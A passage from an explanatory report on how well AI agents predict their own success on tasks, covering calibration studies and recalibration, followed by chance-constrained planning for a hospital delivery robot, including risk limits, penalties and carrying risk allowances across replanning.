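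The consistent thresholds are good evidence for this, but the value calculation adds little. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 produces a u that rises with money, so the models could not have failed that part of the test. The reply format may also have helped the models stay consistent, because they wrote the probability and then the decision on the same line. The apparent risk aversion could instead be a correction. The models were told in their instructions that a past failure was a sign of overconfidence, so a model that takes an even bet only when its stated probability reaches 80% may be discounting its own estimates.

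An agent that overestimates its chances can lose a lot even when it applies the threshold rule correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished program changes an average 73% chance of being correct, when only 35% were. If each correct submission earns $1, each wrong one costs $1, and the same probabilities apply to every change, the agent expects to make $73 − $27 = $46 over 100 submissions but loses $65 − $35 = $30.

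Overconfidence leads to a bad decision only at some stakes. If a wrong change still costs $1, an agent that estimates a 73% chance of success will submit whenever a correct change pays more than $0.37 (0.27/0.73). At its actual success rate of 35%, submitting is worthwhile only above $1.86 (0.65/0.35). Between those two prices, the agent submits and loses money on average. Below $0.37 it correctly declines, and above $1.86 it is right to submit even though it overestimates its chances.

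### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it learns more about a task. They used ten models and 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing program. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It gave a new forecast after each call and a final one after submitting its work.

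Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked through the tasks, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models got better in the early steps at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but then became worse at it than when they started, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and more slowly on the tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, made this distinction significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models with hidden reasoning did about as well as the others or worse, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

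Kaddour and colleagues had one copy of a model do the work and another copy, which could read files but not change or run anything, estimate the chance of success. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average solution changes 107 lines in about four files. The second copy gave its estimate before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or after seeing the finished change. In another version, they prompted it to look for bugs in the finished change before estimating.

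| Model | Success rate | ECE before | AUROC before | ECE after | AUROC after | ECE, bug-finding | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Before starting a task, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of its chance of success was 99%, so high that its forecasts could differ little between tasks. After the work, the average was 77%, which was 55 percentage points above its actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3.

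All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model gave a task a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised the figure to 82%, and the solution failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC overlap heavily, running from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The agreement among the three models adds little support, since three differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four.

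The estimates usually fell during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop was mostly uninformative, because it was about as large on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, and with Claude it was slightly larger on the successes. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. With the other two models, quitting when confidence fell would have meant abandoning good runs about as readily as bad ones.

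These falling estimates look like the opposite of the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Also, in one the working agent judged itself, while in the other a fresh copy made the forecast after reading the record. It is not clear which difference matters most.

### Looking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest calibration error for every model. In one example, a programmer wanted a book catalogue to return an extra identifier, and the proposed change failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged the one-line addition sensible and given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer had found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and had given the change a 25% chance.

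A prompt can lower calibration error by helping the model notice real faults, or by lowering all its estimates, which brings their average closer to a low success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only lowered estimates across the board, by 0.12 on failed tasks and 0.11 on successful ones. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 and 0.08, and Gemini's by 0.18 and 0.05, which suggests that these two were finding faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The extra checking raised the average cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52, a modest increase if a wrong change is expensive.

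Asking several models for a forecast before the work would not have been a good substitute. All three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Recalibration

If an agent is gloomy or cheerful in a regular way, arithmetic can correct it more cheaply than a prompt. Recalibration takes past forecasts with their outcomes and fits a rule that turns each stated number into a more accurate one. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

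p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·p + b))),

where p is the stated forecast, p′ the corrected one, and a and b are chosen to match the outcomes.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished work, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination, because the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as a is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected forecasts are probably near 0.35, which is close to agent A's approach of giving every job the same number. On the even bet at $1, the agent would decline almost everything and lose little or nothing, instead of losing $30 per 100 changes, but it would not find the 35 changes worth submitting. Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the curve on new tasks, and a curve scored on the same 100 tasks it was fitted to will look better than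 it is.

A correction may also fail to carry over to other kinds of work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four older models, including GPT-4o, could predict facts such as medical and financial outcomes from the records in 31 datasets. The models' probabilities often ranked the cases usefully but were consistently too high on one dataset and too low on another, so a correction learned on the first would make the second worse. These were predictions about the world and not about the models' own work, but an operator who recalibrates a coding agent on small repairs should expect a similar problem with large ones. The models' ratings of their own skill at a whole dataset were also an unreliable guide to how well they would do.

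### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models have replaced every model in Barkan's and Kaddour's experiments. The most recent models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three strongest models in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, are GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the closest recent match to the earlier experiments, asked three models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before they took any action. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights are public, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. On the same two sets, two models small enough to run on a personal computer overestimated by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

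Suvarna and colleagues also ran each model 32 times on every task, which gives a direct estimate of its chance of success. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Some of this advantage comes from its higher success rate. It completed 72.8% of its attempts, so answering 0.728 every time would have scored 0.20 or better. Its forecasts were therefore no more accurate overall than always forecasting its average success rate, though the operator would need past results to know that rate.

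Other studies tested how well agents judge work they have already finished, and the results differ by model. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents wrote programs and estimated how they would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, and several times predicted a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models' confidence in their answers to questions. On the ordinary version of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers more than 90% confidence, with an average of about 98%, but was right about 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that version and slightly overconfident when the evidence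 was buried in other material.

The evidence for the newest models is only indirect. *NIBench* (2026) had agents analyse brain-imaging data and judge whether scientific claims were supported, contradicted or undecided. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. Judging a claim about the brain is a different skill from judging one's own chances, so these results are not enough to conclude that GPT-6 Astra has become cautious about its own work. But the range of results since mid-2026 suggests that correcting every model for overconfidence would now be wrong for some of them, and that operators need to measure each model separately.

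They also need to measure it with the software they intend to use. *Embodied First Exam* ran the same models in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and relay messages. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the core tests in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a forecast that was perfectly calibrated in Codex would be 12 points too high in Claude Code.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

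All these forecasts came from models that had not been specially trained to make them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state with every action the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Most earlier training of this kind had rewarded confidence in the current answer or step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this is not enough, because an agent can recover from a failed step.

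The model attempted each task six times, and each attempt ended in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0). For each step with stated confidence c, training gave a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², plus smaller terms for things like the format of the reply. The main term is one minus the Brier score, so it is highest on average when the model states its true chance of success.

On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the untrained agent completed 20% of its attempts, and training left that roughly unchanged. Training with four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning to be pessimistic in general. Its average stated confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The agent also became somewhat better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those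 that would fail, as the AUROC in the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara compared the agent with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken and rates each later step as less promising. Over all steps, this counter had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.74 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. It also beat the trained agents on their own runs, for example by 0.84 to 0.80. The counter does well because a successful attempt ends when the chore is done, while a failing one continues, so most late steps belong to failures. In the first three steps its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A step counter can therefore help an agent decide whether to give up on a long run, but not whether to start one. If an experiment pools all the steps, an agent can also appear to have foresight when its confidence only reflects how long it has been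 working.

Hathidara then tested whether the trained agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail or which attempts are going badly. On ALFWorld, the agent got better at recognising the tasks it tends to fail, and this improvement appeared as early as the first step. Before training, in a small check where the agent always gave its most likely reply, it had stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 on the first step of all 64 tasks. Training made no detectable difference to how well the agent's confidence in the first three steps distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, although at most 20 tasks had both outcomes. Knowing which tasks it tends to fail helps an agent that can decline or ask for help, but an agent deciding whether to continue or restart the same task needs to judge the attempt. On a second set of text games, TextWorld, that ability did improve at the start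 of an attempt, but Hathidara could not rule out that the agent had merely become more consistent in writing its confidence in the required format.

The practical gains were mixed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. But an operator who used early confidence to pick the better half of the tasks would have had a success rate of about 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it. Each version also comes from a single training run of a small model that was already old.

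An operator may be able to estimate an agent's chance of success without asking it. In recordings of the untrained model on ALFWorld, the average uncertainty in its choice of words predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for its stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) similarly estimates a coding agent's chance of success from the model's word probabilities and internal activations.

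### Knowing and acting

Even a good forecast doesn't help an agent that fails to act on it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) distinguishes two failures in agents that have to decide whether to use an outside tool. Some misjudge what they can do unaided, while others judge it correctly but don't act on that judgment.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure such a gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid that it could see in full at every step. The researchers trained classifiers to predict, from the model's internal activations, where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They treated these predictions as the model's belief state. They also used its past moves to estimate how much it valued each position.

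The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the agent's belief minus the expected value of the move it actually makes. If one move is worth 8 under that belief and another is worth 5, an agent that picks the second has a gap of 3. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. After reasoning, the classifiers found the model's exact position less often, 13% of the time instead of 35%, so more accurate beliefs about the grid do not explain the smaller gap.

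In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. Its changes of mind also had little to do with correcting its beliefs. In the decisions where Okcu and colleagues questioned the model about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned. Only 14 of those changes came with a switch between right and wrong in any of its answers.

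The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate of what the model values is poor. The estimate predicted 29% of new moves correctly before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values, and some of the narrowing may only mean that the estimate fits better after reasoning. The beliefs were also about walls and doors, not about the agent's own chance of success.

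The best evidence that models act on their forecasts of success is still the contract experiment, in which their choices closely followed the chances they stated. But the models in that experiment wrote down a probability just before choosing, and an agent in ordinary use may never state one. A cautious designer can have the agent state its estimate, then have a separate program correct the estimate using past results, compare it with the threshold and decide whether to start. That decision will then follow from the corrected estimate, but it will be only as good as that estimate.

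## A limit on the probability of harmful failure

Under a chance constraint, the agent looks for the most rewarding plan whose probability of harmful failure is at most Δ, the risk limit. The hospital sets Δ instead of the penalty H.

The method grew out of a problem with heating oil. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a plan for making, storing and distributing oil when demand depended on the weather. Company policy was to meet all demand, but the weather could create more demand than the company could cover, and had done so several times. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant preparing for weather that knew the company's plans and wished it harm. The researchers replaced this with a rule that had to hold "almost all, but not all, the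 time". Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the method in general terms. In its usual form the constraint is

Pr(g(x(b), b) ≥ 0) ≥ α,

where b stands for the random quantities, x(b) for the decisions made in response to them, and g is zero or more when the requirement holds. The risk limit Δ is 1 − α.

### The chance-constrained MDP

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, apply the constraint to a Markov decision process. They divide the states into safe states and failure states, and assume that entering a failure state ends the mission. The execution risk of a plan is the probability that the agent enters a failure state at some point from now to the end. It satisfies

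er(s) = r(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) er(s′),

where r is the chance that the next action leads straight to a failure state and the sum runs over the safe states that might come next. The planning problem is then to maximise expected reward subject to er(s₀) ≤ Δ, where s₀ is the starting state.

Suppose the hospital robot has a 1% chance of losing control on the lower half of the ramp and, if it gets that far, a 2.02% chance on the upper half. Its execution risk at the bottom is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0202, or about 0.03. Halfway up, the risk is 0.0202. Ayton and Williams take the notation from *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016), where the agent cannot observe its state directly and so must also allow for the chance that it has already failed without noticing.

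Before any penalty for harm, the ramp earns 9, the corridor 8 and the porter 6.7. With Δ = 0.01, the ramp's execution risk of 0.03 is too high, so the robot takes the corridor, which earns more than the porter. With Δ = 0.002, only the porter's risk of 0.001 is low enough. If Δ is below 0.001, no delivery plan meets the limit, so the robot has to decline.

### Limits on steps and limits on plans

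A designer can also apply the limit to each step. Charnes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between individual chance constraints, each with its own probability, and a joint constraint that requires all the conditions to hold together. Over 100 steps, a limit of 1% per step permits a 63% chance of harm overall if the risks are independent. To keep the risk for the whole run within 1%, the robot could take a risk of only about 0.01% per step if it spread the risk evenly.

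Limiting the total risk of a plan has the advantage that a robot need not spread the risk evenly across steps. The robot might run a 0.9% risk at one awkward doorway and almost none elsewhere. A limit of 0.01% per step would forbid the doorway, even if the alternative were a long detour. But a program can check a per-step limit without knowing what the robot will do later.

Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, calculate a path's risk as one minus the product of the chances of surviving each hazard at each step, given that the robot has survived so far. They stress that the danger at a place can depend on how the robot got there. For example, a tether can catch on something the robot passed long before, and a map that gives each location a fixed risk would leave out this danger. In 2007 rescuers lowered a tethered robot through a borehole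 into the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah. It failed on all four runs, and on one the tether tangled and broke.

Xiao and colleagues count getting stuck as well as crashing, so their formula needs care here. It would make the corridor twice as risky as the ramp.

### Expected costs and worst outcomes

A constrained MDP (Altman 1999, cited by Ayton and Williams) gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The table shows both measures for the hospital robot, with a loss of 100 for a harmful failure and no other losses.

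| Plan | Reward before harm | Execution risk | Expected loss | Mean loss in the worst 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 9.0 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Corridor | 8.0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Porter | 6.7 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

For the corridor, the worst ten trips in 1,000 include five harmful failures on average, so the mean loss among those ten is 50.

A chance constraint is a constrained MDP when a harmful failure costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the run ends at the first harmful failure. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of harm. If the run continues after a failure, the two can differ. Suppose a robot has a faulty brake on 0.2% of its trips and hits five people on each of those trips. The probability of harm is 0.002, but the expected number of people hit is 0.01. The robot therefore meets a limit of 0.005 on the probability of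 harm but exceeds the same limit on the expected number of people hit.

If every harmful failure costs at least 1, the expected cost is never smaller than the probability of harm, so keeping the expected cost below Δ also keeps the probability of harm below Δ. The objection in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) that a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of failure is therefore too strong. But the cost limit also rejects plans that a chance constraint would accept, as with the faulty brake.

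*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) suggests CVaR as one possible constraint for avoiding collisions. When all harmful failures are equally bad, CVaR gives no information beyond the execution risk, and it can hide differences in risk between routes. A route with a 10% chance of harm would score 100 in the table, the same as the ramp. CVaR is more useful when harms vary in size. A plan certain to cause a scratch with a loss of 1 has the same expected loss as a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury with a loss of 1,000. Their CVaRs, the mean losses in the worst 1% of trips, are 1 and 100. To use CVaR, however, the hospital must again put harms on a numerical scale.

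### Whether a large penalty does the same work

Many designers would drop the constraint and give harm a large penalty instead. This works in the original hospital example, because any H between 40 and 325 sends the robot down the corridor, as Δ = 0.01 does.

A designer can guarantee compliance without knowing which plan the robot will choose. Declining earns 0 with no risk of harm, and no plan earns more than 9 before the penalty for harm is subtracted. The robot will therefore never choose a plan whose expected penalty, er × H, is more than 9. Setting H = 900 keeps the execution risk, er, at or below 0.01. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a general result of this type, in which the penalty that guarantees compliance grows as the permitted probability shrinks.

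However, at H = 900 the robot asks the porter instead of taking the corridor, because the porter's expected value is 5.8 and the corridor's is 3.5. The robot gives up 1.3 of reward to be ten times safer than the limit requires. If the penalty is raised above 6,700, the robot delivers nothing. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that as the penalty for failure goes to infinity, the best plan becomes one with the lowest possible risk, however much reward it gives up.

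Sometimes no value of H leads the robot to the plan the designer wants. Suppose beds now block the corridor more often, so that its success probability falls from 0.80 to 0.69 and its harmless failures rise from 0.195 to 0.305. The risk of harm is still 0.005, and the corridor's expected value is 6.9 − 0.005H. This is better than the ramp only if H is above 84, and better than the porter only if H is below 50, so no H makes the corridor the best plan. The robot takes the ramp when H is below about 79 and asks the porter when it is higher. A limit of Δ = 0.01 rules out the ramp, and the robot takes the corridor because its 6.9 beats the porter's 6.7.

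Ayton and Williams give a similar example with one decision and three actions. When the penalty is below 125, the agent chooses an action that breaks the limit. When it is above 125, the agent chooses the lower-earning of the two actions that comply. No penalty makes it choose the better one. They credit Undurti and How's *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs* (2010) with discovering such cases. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) puts constrained MDPs in a wider class of problems that a single fixed reward for each state and action cannot express.

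A penalty can also apply to excess risk instead of to each harmful failure. If the robot loses K times the amount by which a plan's execution risk exceeds 0.01, the ramp is worth 9 − 0.02K and the altered corridor is still worth 6.9, so any K above 105 gives the right choice. But the robot has to know the execution risk of the whole plan to calculate this penalty, so it saves none of the work that a constraint requires.

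According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as one on the square of the excess, usually matches the constraint exactly only as K goes to infinity, because it barely penalizes a very small excess. But large values of K can make learning erratic and the agent overcautious.

There is also a practical argument for constraints. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that most problems are easiest to state with several objectives. A hospital manager can judge a limit of one harmful failure in 100 trips without knowing the routes, but the effect of H = 84 depends on the reward from every route.

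### Choosing a plan by lottery

With the altered corridor, the robot can earn more by choosing its plan at random. If it takes the ramp with probability 0.31 and otherwise asks the porter, its execution risk is 0.31 × 0.03 + 0.69 × 0.001, or just under 0.01. Its expected reward is about 7.41, compared with 6.9 for the corridor. Choosing at random can also help with the original corridor. If the robot takes the ramp on one trip in five and the corridor on the rest, its risk is exactly 0.01 and its expected reward is 8.2 instead of 8.

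Planners have used randomisation of this kind for decades. Rossman's 1977 paper on reservoir management, cited in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), has "randomized release rules" in its title. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on its long-run average costs needs to randomise in at most K states. An agent can also mix plans over time. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the penalties change from one period to the next, and the agent's plan changes with them. A hospital robot whose penalty kept moving above and below 79 would alternate between the ramp and the porter.

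Before the draw, the lottery keeps the risk to everyone in the building within the limit, and it gains the hospital about 0.5 per trip. However, after an unlucky draw, the robot goes up the ramp at three times the permitted risk, even though the corridor is available and would meet the limit. Ayton and Williams add that randomised plans are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and that people can interpret and repeat a fixed plan more easily.

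If the hospital's limit is meant to hold down the number of injuries per thousand trips, the lottery does that. But if the hospital has promised that no trip will carry more than a 1% risk, the lottery breaks that promise on 31% of trips. For a heavy machine among patients, a limit on each trip's risk seems easier to defend, because after an injury investigators would want to know why the robot was on the ramp, and the hospital would struggle to justify a random choice. The lottery also makes no sense for a hospital with a definite H, because the lottery's value always lies between those of the ramp and the porter, so one of the two is at least as good.

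### Severity and the choice of Δ

A chance constraint treats a bruise and a death alike if both count as harmful failures. A designer can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for different kinds of failure. Ono and colleagues describe a passenger in a small automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford and spend time over a scenic area on the way. The passenger accepts a 1% chance that the flight misses part of this plan, but only a 0.0001% chance that it enters a storm or a no-fly zone. The hospital could likewise set one limit for any contact with a person and a much lower one for serious injury, though harms of different severity within each category would still count the same.

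Another complaint is that any choice of Δ is arbitrary. In the original example, though, the robot takes the corridor at every limit from 0.005 to just under 0.03, so two managers could choose limits that differ by a factor of five and still get the same plan.

Where the choice of Δ matters, the hospital can check what value it implies for a harmful failure. With the altered corridor and lotteries allowed, raising Δ by 0.001 gains the robot about 0.079 of reward. A hospital that permits the extra risk for that gain is therefore valuing a harmful failure at no more than about 79, or eight deliveries. If that seems too low for a broken hip, the limit is too loose. The hospital still has to judge what an injury is worth, but it can start from a limit and see whether the implied value is tolerable.

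In *A Generalized Chance Constraint Programming Problem*, Ishii, Nishida and Nanbu (1978) make the probability level one of the planner's choices. To choose it sensibly, the planner also needs some measure of what extra safety is worth, which brings back a form of penalty.

Xiao and colleagues object instead that a plan which meets a hand-picked threshold need not be the safest one. They prefer to minimise risk among the paths that lead to the goal. The hospital robot would then always ask the porter, however much the porter's time was worth, and it would never move if it were also allowed to decline the task.

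### Spending the whole allowance

A fixed limit gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. Suppose one route earns a reward of 8.00 with a risk of 0.001 and another earns 8.01 with a risk of 0.0099. If the limit is Δ = 0.01, the agent takes the second route and accepts almost ten times the risk for 0.01 more reward.

Ayton and Williams discuss this problem with an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low fixed limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even when the best samples are beside them. With a high one, it goes close to obstacles for samples that are hardly better than the rest. They therefore let the limit rise with the plan's expected reward, so that the constraint becomes

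er(s₀) ≤ Δ(expected reward).

The function Δ must not decrease as the reward rises, and it must be concave, so each extra unit of reward allows no more additional risk than the one before.

With Δ(x) = 0.001x, the route that earns 8.01 may have a risk of at most 0.00801, so the robot rejects it and takes the safer route. This only partly answers the objection. If the rejected route had a risk of 0.008, it would be within the limit, and the robot would accept eight times the risk for a gain of 0.01. Adding a small penalty of H = 40 fixes this, because the safer route is then worth 7.96 and the other 7.69. A designer can use the limit to exclude plans that are too dangerous and the penalty to choose among the rest.

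A limit that depends on expected reward also has a disadvantage. Ayton and Williams point out, when discussing computation, that higher rewards in one branch of a plan allow more risk in another branch that has little to do with it. The vehicle could take a greater risk near a cliff because it expects good samples in open water. The limit would also allow more risk if the vehicle had overestimated the value of the samples.

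### When the allowance is renewed

Agents often plan a short way ahead, act, and plan again. Ayton and Williams warn that the mission as a whole can exceed the limit even if each short plan meets it. If a robot makes 50 plans and runs a 1% risk of harmful failure on each before replanning, its chance of a harmful failure during the mission is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, even though every plan met a 1% limit.

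The total risk depends on how much of each plan's risk the robot takes before it replans. If each plan covers ten steps with the risk spread evenly, and the robot carries out only the first step before replanning, the total over 50 steps is about 4.9%, which is still nearly five times the limit.

One could argue that the robot is entitled to a fresh 1%, since it has harmed nobody so far and the earlier risks are over. But the hospital wanted no more than one mission in 100 to end in harm, and if every surviving robot gets a new allowance, about 40 in 100 will. The robot therefore has to carry forward what is left. If it has run a risk r and come through safely, the allowance for the rest of the mission is

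Δ′ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r).

With Δ = 0.01 and r = 0.004, this leaves 0.00602. This is slightly above 0.006 because the robot faces the remaining risk only in the 99.6% of missions that reach this point.

Carrying the allowance forward also deals with a problem that arises even without replanning. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Rocks damage its wheels at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Tunnel B has no rocks, while tunnel A is more rewarding but has rocks with probability 0.5. The rover first checks tunnel A with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of taking tunnel A is 8 if the sensor detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly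 5 and meets the limit. But when the sensor detects rocks, a rover following this plan still enters a tunnel that probably has them, although a clear one is available.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The constraint itself causes it, not a faulty algorithm, because a low expected cost after good readings can offset a high one after bad readings. Replanning doesn't fully solve the problem. In a simplified version, always taking tunnel A earns 12 and choosing tunnel B at the start earns 10. A rover that sets out for tunnel A and replans after a bad reading switches to B, and on average earns less than if it had chosen B at the start. Ho and colleagues instead require that, at every point in the run, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come stays within the original limit. The rover then takes the possible switch into account from the start. If any plan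 satisfies this rule, at least one of the best plans that do so involves no random choice of actions.

The same averaging occurs with probabilities of harm. Suppose another hospital ramp is dry on 90% of days, when the risk is 0.2%, and wet on the rest, when the risk is 8%. A robot that always takes the ramp has an overall risk of 0.98%, which meets a 1% limit, even though it can see when the ramp is wet. Charnes and colleagues had already distinguished constraints on the total probability, calculated in advance, from constraints on the conditional probability, given what the decision-maker has observed. Under a conditional limit of 1%, the robot could take the ramp only when it is dry.

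Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a rule with two thresholds, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − ε over the observations the robot may receive, its estimated probability of being safe must be at least δ at every step. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.99, the robot can satisfy the rule by taking the corridor on wet days. Always taking the ramp would break the rule, because on 10% of days the robot would knowingly run an 8% risk.

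Even if the robot carries the limit forward correctly during a delivery, the limit resets for the next one. The corridor route has a risk of 0.005 per trip, so it meets the limit of Δ = 0.01 every time, but after about 140 trips the chance that the robot has harmed somebody is one half. A hospital that wants to limit injuries per year has to set a yearly limit and calculate the limit for each trip from it.

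## Finding a plan that keeps within the limit

An ordinary planner works backwards from the end of a task and chooses the best action in each situation separately. This method doesn't work when there is a limit on the risk of the whole plan, because the more risk the robot accepts in one situation, the less it can accept in others.

Suppose the hospital robot has to reach another building, and the lift is broken on half of its trips. It can always take a careful route, which earns 8 with a 0.2% risk of harmful failure. It can also take a quick route with a 1.6% risk, which earns 10 when the lift works and 9 when it doesn't. With Δ = 0.01, the robot cannot take the quick route every time. The best fixed plan is to take it only when the lift works, for an overall risk of 0.9% and an expected reward of 9. If the quick route earned only 8.5 with a working lift, the robot should take it only when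 the lift is broken. The best action when the lift is broken therefore depends on how much the quick route earns when the lift works.

Comparing whole plans takes too long. If a robot makes five moves, with three actions to choose from and two possible results each time, there are 7,776 (6⁵) possible runs. But there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, fixed plans, because each plan has to name an action for 31 situations.

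Ayton and Williams cite two results on how hard the problem is. Altman (1999) showed that a computer can find the best randomised plan in time polynomial in the size of the model. Feinberg (2000) showed that finding the best deterministic plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Randomised plans are easier to find because a planner can treat the problem as a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities x(s, a) that the robot will be in state s and take action a. The expected reward and the execution risk are both weighted sums of these probabilities, and standard software can maximise one sum under a limit on the other. In the lift example, the best solution also takes the quick route on one in seven of the trips when the lift is broken, which brings the risk to exactly 1% and the reward to 9.07. Finding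 a fixed plan requires a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Even the linear program has to list every state, which is impossible for the largest problems.

### Sharing out the risk

Ono and colleagues avoid listing states in their p-Sulu planner, which steers vehicles through continuous space. They start from Boole's inequality, which holds whether or not the failures are independent:

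Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(Fₙ).

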